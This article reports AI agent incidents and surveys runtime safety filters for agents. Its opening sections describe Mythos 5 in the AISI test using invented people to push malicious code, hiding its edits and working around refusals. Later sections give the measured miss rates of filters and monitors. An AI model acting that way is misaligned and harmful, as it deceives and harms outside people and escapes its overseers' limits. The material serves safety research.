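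Anthropic's decision to leave certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed. The exercises rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. In a later test, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

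### Working around restrictions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an incident in July when it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

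In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

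AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a false statement about access can't explain this. It had also disabled the filters that normally block hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Willison, a software developer and commentator, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under such conditions. AISI agrees that its choices contributed, but notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

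In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an analysis based on simulated replays of the test. In these replays, Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The analysis found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

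Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. A model that recognises a test may treat it as harmless and attack, or it may behave well because its conduct is likely to be judged. Better scores in a simulation therefore can't settle the disagreement.

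On 9 October, Anthropic published a separate report on cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Some of the cases arose in internal use, so instructions to attack a target in a security exercise can't explain the whole pattern. A simpler explanation is that agents learn in training to get past obstacles and can mistake a website's refusal for a technical fault. But an agent may also recognise a refusal and carry on anyway. To find out which happened, developers would need to replay these cases with clearer refusals, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Either way, the set-up was at fault if an agent that only needed to read a page could submit something to it.

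### Why incidents don't give a rate

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can invent people to deceive a stranger without anyone telling it to, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. Researchers can also replay such an incident with one sentence changed and compare the results, which can reveal the mechanism. But it is hard to determine how often the behavior occurs, because that depends on cases that nobody reports and on conditions that may be rare.

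Unusually, both organisations counted their runs, but the rates they found differ widely. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The rates depend on the models, their tasks and access, and what each organisation counted. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

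The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed one, and the two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Dividing the known incidents by that number would give a very low but meaningless rate, because the search deliberately included many transcripts from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking.

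The rate of misbehavior in ordinary use is the chance that the dangerous conditions arise, multiplied by the chance that the agent misbehaves when they do. Replications estimate only the second number. Suppose a model misbehaves in 82% of cases where its task is impossible, its limits are unclear and it has a way out. These conditions would lead to about 8 violations per 100,000 tasks if they arose in one task in 10,000, and 820 if they arose in one in 100. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions occur in real deployments.

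## Trials of safeguards that act while an agent runs

Reminders and pinned rules change a model's input, but the model can still fail to follow them. A filter between the model and its tools can block the action itself. The simplest filters check each action separately, which is not enough when the harm comes later.

Suppose an agent has $100 and owes $30 on each of the next two days, before any income arrives. It wants to buy something for $50. A filter that only checks the balance allows this, because $50 remains. The first bill then reduces the balance to $20, and the agent can't pay the second. To pay both bills, it can spend at most $40.

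### The safe set

After the $50 purchase, the agent still has money and has missed no payment, but it can no longer avoid bankruptcy. The safe set excludes such situations because it contains only those from which some course of action keeps the system away from unacceptable outcomes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that meeting a constraint now does not ensure that a system can meet it later.

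Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards from failure. If each bill is $30, an agent with one bill left needs at least $30. With two bills left it needs at least $60, because it must still have $30 after paying the first. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. If each quantity can take 100 values, two quantities give 10,000 situations and six give a trillion.

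Schoellig and colleagues also describe filters that keep a backup plan instead of computing the whole safe set. In the example, the plan could be to buy nothing more. Before each purchase, the filter simulates this plan, which works after spending $40 but not after spending $50. This takes much less computation, but the filter may block an action that is safe only under a different backup plan.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

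A barrier function h measures how far a system is from the edge of the safe set. Here h can be the balance minus the unpaid bills, which starts at $40. Paying a bill leaves h unchanged, because the balance and the debt fall together, while a purchase lowers h by its price. The agent is safe as long as h is not negative. A filter can also limit how much of the margin one step may use:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) · h(current state), with a between 0 and 1

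With a = 1, the agent may spend all $40 at once. With a = 0.5, it may spend at most half of the remaining margin each time, which allows $20, then $10, then $5. A small a makes the filter intervene early, which helps when measurements are noisy or corrections take time.

The same condition can also bring a system back within its limit. If h is −$10 and a is 0.5, the next h must be at least −$5, so the agent might have to return $5 worth of goods, which works only if the shop accepts returns. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proves both properties for machines with linear dynamics, under stated conditions. Its filter for an electric motor takes at most 28 microseconds per decision.

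### A filter learned from outcomes

Nobody can easily write down h for a situation that an agent knows only from a page of text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore trained a language model with one billion parameters to estimate it. Their filter, ReGuard, works on z, the model's internal representation of the text. It estimates

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure)

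For each possible action, ReGuard estimates the smallest distance from failure that the system will reach if it does its best to stay safe. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. ReGuard learned by trial and error in a simulator that supplied the true distance to failure. It can guard other models without access to their weights.

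In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles and could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each system did all the steering.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter with direct access to the car's position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model of the same size, trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
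| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5 favours ReGuard, which had trained on this task for 66 hours, while GPT-5 got only a prompt. The same-size model is a fairer comparison because it also trained on the task, and its poor result suggests that training on real outcomes works better than training on another model's opinion of each action. However, ReGuard was too optimistic about its own recovery manoeuvres and recognised only 56% of those that were going to fail.

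In the shopping test, ReGuard had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. It succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o did equally well without training, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to establish much, and a short program that removed the five most expensive items would have done at least as well.

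### Why correcting an action can be safer than refusing it

Many guardrails only block actions, but a car heading for an obstacle will crash if it doesn't steer. Pandya and colleagues tested a guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate because runs ended before the car could crash, but the driving models reached the goal no more often with it than without it.

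Giving this guardrail a good recovery policy hardly helped, because it had learned to recognise a crash only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. The filter that checks only today's balance has the same weakness. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it could intervene while recovery was still possible.

Stopping an agent can also do harm in ordinary software. If an agent closes a shop's checkout to update prices and a filter then halts the agent, the checkout stays closed. A filter for such an agent needs a fallback action, such as restoring the old prices and reopening the checkout.

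Sometimes the fallback can only act by advising a person. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but with a driver who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent, it fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to phrase the advice.

### A statistical certificate for tool use

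*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) offers a formal guarantee, which ReGuard lacks, for agents that call tools. An engineer first describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "holds permission to write" or "has issued a destructive command", and lists the types of action and every result each could have. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and must always end the task safely.

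Logs of earlier runs then supply the probabilities. For each situation and action, the method counts how often each result occurred and works out which probabilities the data cannot rule out. It assumes the worst of these, and also that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions, and over plausible probabilities p, of Σ p(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

V₀ is 1 in an unsafe situation and 0 elsewhere, and Vₖ(s) is an upper bound on the chance of harm within k steps from situation s. If the bound for the whole task is too high, the method forbids additional actions until the bound is low enough. The general undecidability results do not prevent this calculation, because the number of situations is finite and the task has a fixed number of steps.

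The certificate sets an upper limit on the chance of harm that holds, with 95% confidence, for every agent that keeps to the permitted actions. If engineers repeated the procedure with fresh logs, the resulting limit would hold at least 95% of the time. Because the limit covers every agent behind the filter, a company can change models without recalculating it.

The method is cautious. Suppose an action has two possible results, one of them harmful, and all 10,000 logged uses had the harmless one. If the certificate covers 200 combinations of situation and action at once, it must still allow for a 2.1% chance of harm from each use.

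Baheri and Wei checked the certificate on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. They built filters from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed within the certified limit in all 200 cases. In one example, the certified limit was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. The filter in that example blocked about half of all combinations of situation and action.

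The second test used a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing a production file. The logs came from a scripted agent that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler method treated results missing from the logs as impossible and certified zero risk, but an agent that chose the worst actions this method permitted caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treated actions missing from the logs as potentially dangerous, and it prevented the harm by forbidding about 4 of 96 combinations.

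The researchers then put seven controllers behind the filter: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 models at two levels of randomness each. None caused harm in 1,050 runs. Without the filter, one had caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. Hidden malicious instructions, present in 39 of each controller's 150 runs, explain only part of the harm. Without the filter, the model with 3 billion parameters, at its less random setting, caused harm in about 118 runs, so at least 79 of those were its own mistakes.

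The filter also raised that model's task success from 3.3% to 38.7%. The harness blocked the forbidden command and prompted the model again, and the model then went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, also at its less random setting, began every run with a forbidden command and never finished the task, but it always halted safely.

The absence of harm is less surprising than it sounds, because the filter blocked every route to harm in the simulation. The result confirms that the filter works when the engineer has described the danger correctly.

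The certificate's guarantee weakens on longer tasks because it assumes that the chosen facts contain everything from the agent's history that affects what happens next. If history outside those facts can shift the probabilities by half a percentage point per step, ten steps add 5 points to the risk limit, as much as the whole risk budget in the file-system test. At 200 steps the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Baheri and Wei can test the assumption on logs. Their test detected a problem when they deleted the fact about confirmation, but passing it does not prove that the chosen facts are complete. The risk limit also applies to each task separately, so a 5% limit would allow an average of five harmful outcomes in 100 tasks.

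### Predicting consequences in words

Another approach uses a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets a project running by changing a computer's main Python version. The change breaks other services that depend on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the system. The paper's guardrail predicts short-term and long-term consequences and compares them with written policies. If the risk is too high, it explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan.

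Chen and colleagues report more than 97.6% safety on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that judge only the current step. But they measured that gain on a benchmark where they classify all the risks as short-term, so it is weak evidence that long-range prediction works.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions with four newer models in November. In one condition, the agent could consult a prediction and ignore it. In another, a prediction of a bad outcome blocked the action until the agent revised the action. The table compares this second condition with having no predictions. The workflow columns are scores out of 100.

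| Model | Kept to rules in office workflows | Completed the workflows | Finished household tasks safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Binding predictions made all four models follow the workflow rules more closely, but three models completed less of the work, and only Gemini finished more household tasks safely. The guardrail used 6.3 times as many tokens in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Optional predictions made two models break the workflow rules more often.

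One problem is that the predictions get less accurate further ahead, which is where this approach is supposed to help. Overall accuracy can hide this. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but misses every risky one. Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions and found that some of the safety gains remained, so the interruption may work partly as a reminder to be careful, even when the prediction is wrong.

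### What strict filters cost

Whatever evidence a filter uses, it can mistakenly let a harmful action through or block useful work. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a filter with fixed information can reduce one of these errors only so far without increasing the other. He then tried to calibrate 23 language models as judges so that each would miss at most 5% of harmful requests, but every one ended up blocking everything.

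That result is due more to the small sample than to the judges. The calibration method needs at least 19 harmful examples to certify a 5% miss rate, and each half of Ray's data contained only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. His test with a running agent is more informative. A strict filter blocked 78% of the agent's calls and cut its task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lenient one blocked 12% and left success nearly unchanged, at 24.3%, but did not clearly reduce harm.

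Ray also shows that records of an agent running without a filter are not enough to determine how it will behave with one. When a filter stops an agent from deleting a file, one agent may give up while another may overwrite the file instead. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem in their certificate by assuming that the agent responds in the most dangerous way the filter permits.

A filter can reduce an agent's success rate much less if it applies to the right step. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of making an agent complete a verification before it changes any records. Restricting the agent to fixed phases of work cut its success rate to 20.0%, and 4.4% of its changes still came too early. Checking each change when the agent requested it eliminated early changes (0 in 467 calls), and the success rate was 49.0%, compared with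 46.2% without such a check.

Designers have also tried to make wrong blocks less disruptive. Baheri and Wei's method first forbids actions that the task rarely needs, and is designed to leave a way to reach the goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a filter that replaces most of the permission questions in its coding agent. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve an action it should block.

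This filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. When the filter blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for another approach. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If each wrong block ended the run instead, and blocks were independent, an agent would have only a 13% chance of completing 500 actions.

The filter missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

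People also approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

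Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter involved serious harm that the user hadn't requested. Users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or the filter, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

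### Filters and open-ended tasks

The purchase example is easy because one number describes the danger and the filter has access to that number. Suppose the agent also has a $20 subscription that renews tomorrow, and the filter doesn't account for it. The true margin is $20, so a filter that allows a $40 purchase lets the agent go bankrupt.

New tools cause similar problems. An agent that can now buy on credit can spend money without changing its balance, so somebody has to add the debt to h. Baheri and Wei's certificate doesn't apply if the tools, permissions or definition of harm change, or if the engineer left out a possible result of an action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a filter's position determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. A filter on tool calls may detect that an agent has started a script but miss what the script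 does.

Some unacceptable outcomes are also hard to define. Ordinary software can enforce a daily limit on payments, but a rule against emailing personal information needs a judge that can recognise such information. Other rules require an action, such as sending a confirmation after a payment, and a filter that only blocks actions can't enforce them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) finds that the failures left after adding such a filter are omissions.

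Pandya and colleagues describe how to define failure as an open research area, and suggest that definitions could come from written rules, other models acting as judges or simulated hindsight. Their method also needs a realistic simulator, which many tasks lack. Baheri and Wei hope to learn the relevant facts from data. Until then, they block any unfamiliar action that could lead to harm, which is safe but could stop much of the work in a task full of new situations. Anthropic's filter can judge actions that nobody listed in advance, but it has a measured miss rate and no guarantee. For an open-ended task, it seems sensible to put hard limits or certificates on the few actions that nobody can undo, and to use a fallible judge for the rest.

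### When no safe action is left

If the agent has already spent $50 and can't return the goods, it will be $10 short whatever it does. A filter that permits only safe actions then has nothing to permit. Control engineers handle this with soft constraints, which allow a violation but penalise its size. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version that adds a penalty to the quantity the controller is minimising:

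J + λ₁ · ε + λ₂ · ε²

J is the ordinary cost, ε is the size of the violation, and the two λ values determine how heavily the violation counts. In the simplest cases, a large enough λ₁ ensures that the controller breaks the constraint only when it has no alternative. The agent would then make no further purchases and miss one payment by $10 rather than miss both by more. ReGuard's estimate works similarly, because the action with the highest value is the least bad one even if every value is negative.

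Baheri and Wei exclude the problem by assuming that HALT is always available and safe. This assumption is reasonable for an agent drafting a document, but not for one halfway through moving a customer database. Its designers would have to make stopping safe first, for example by keeping the old database running until the new one is complete.
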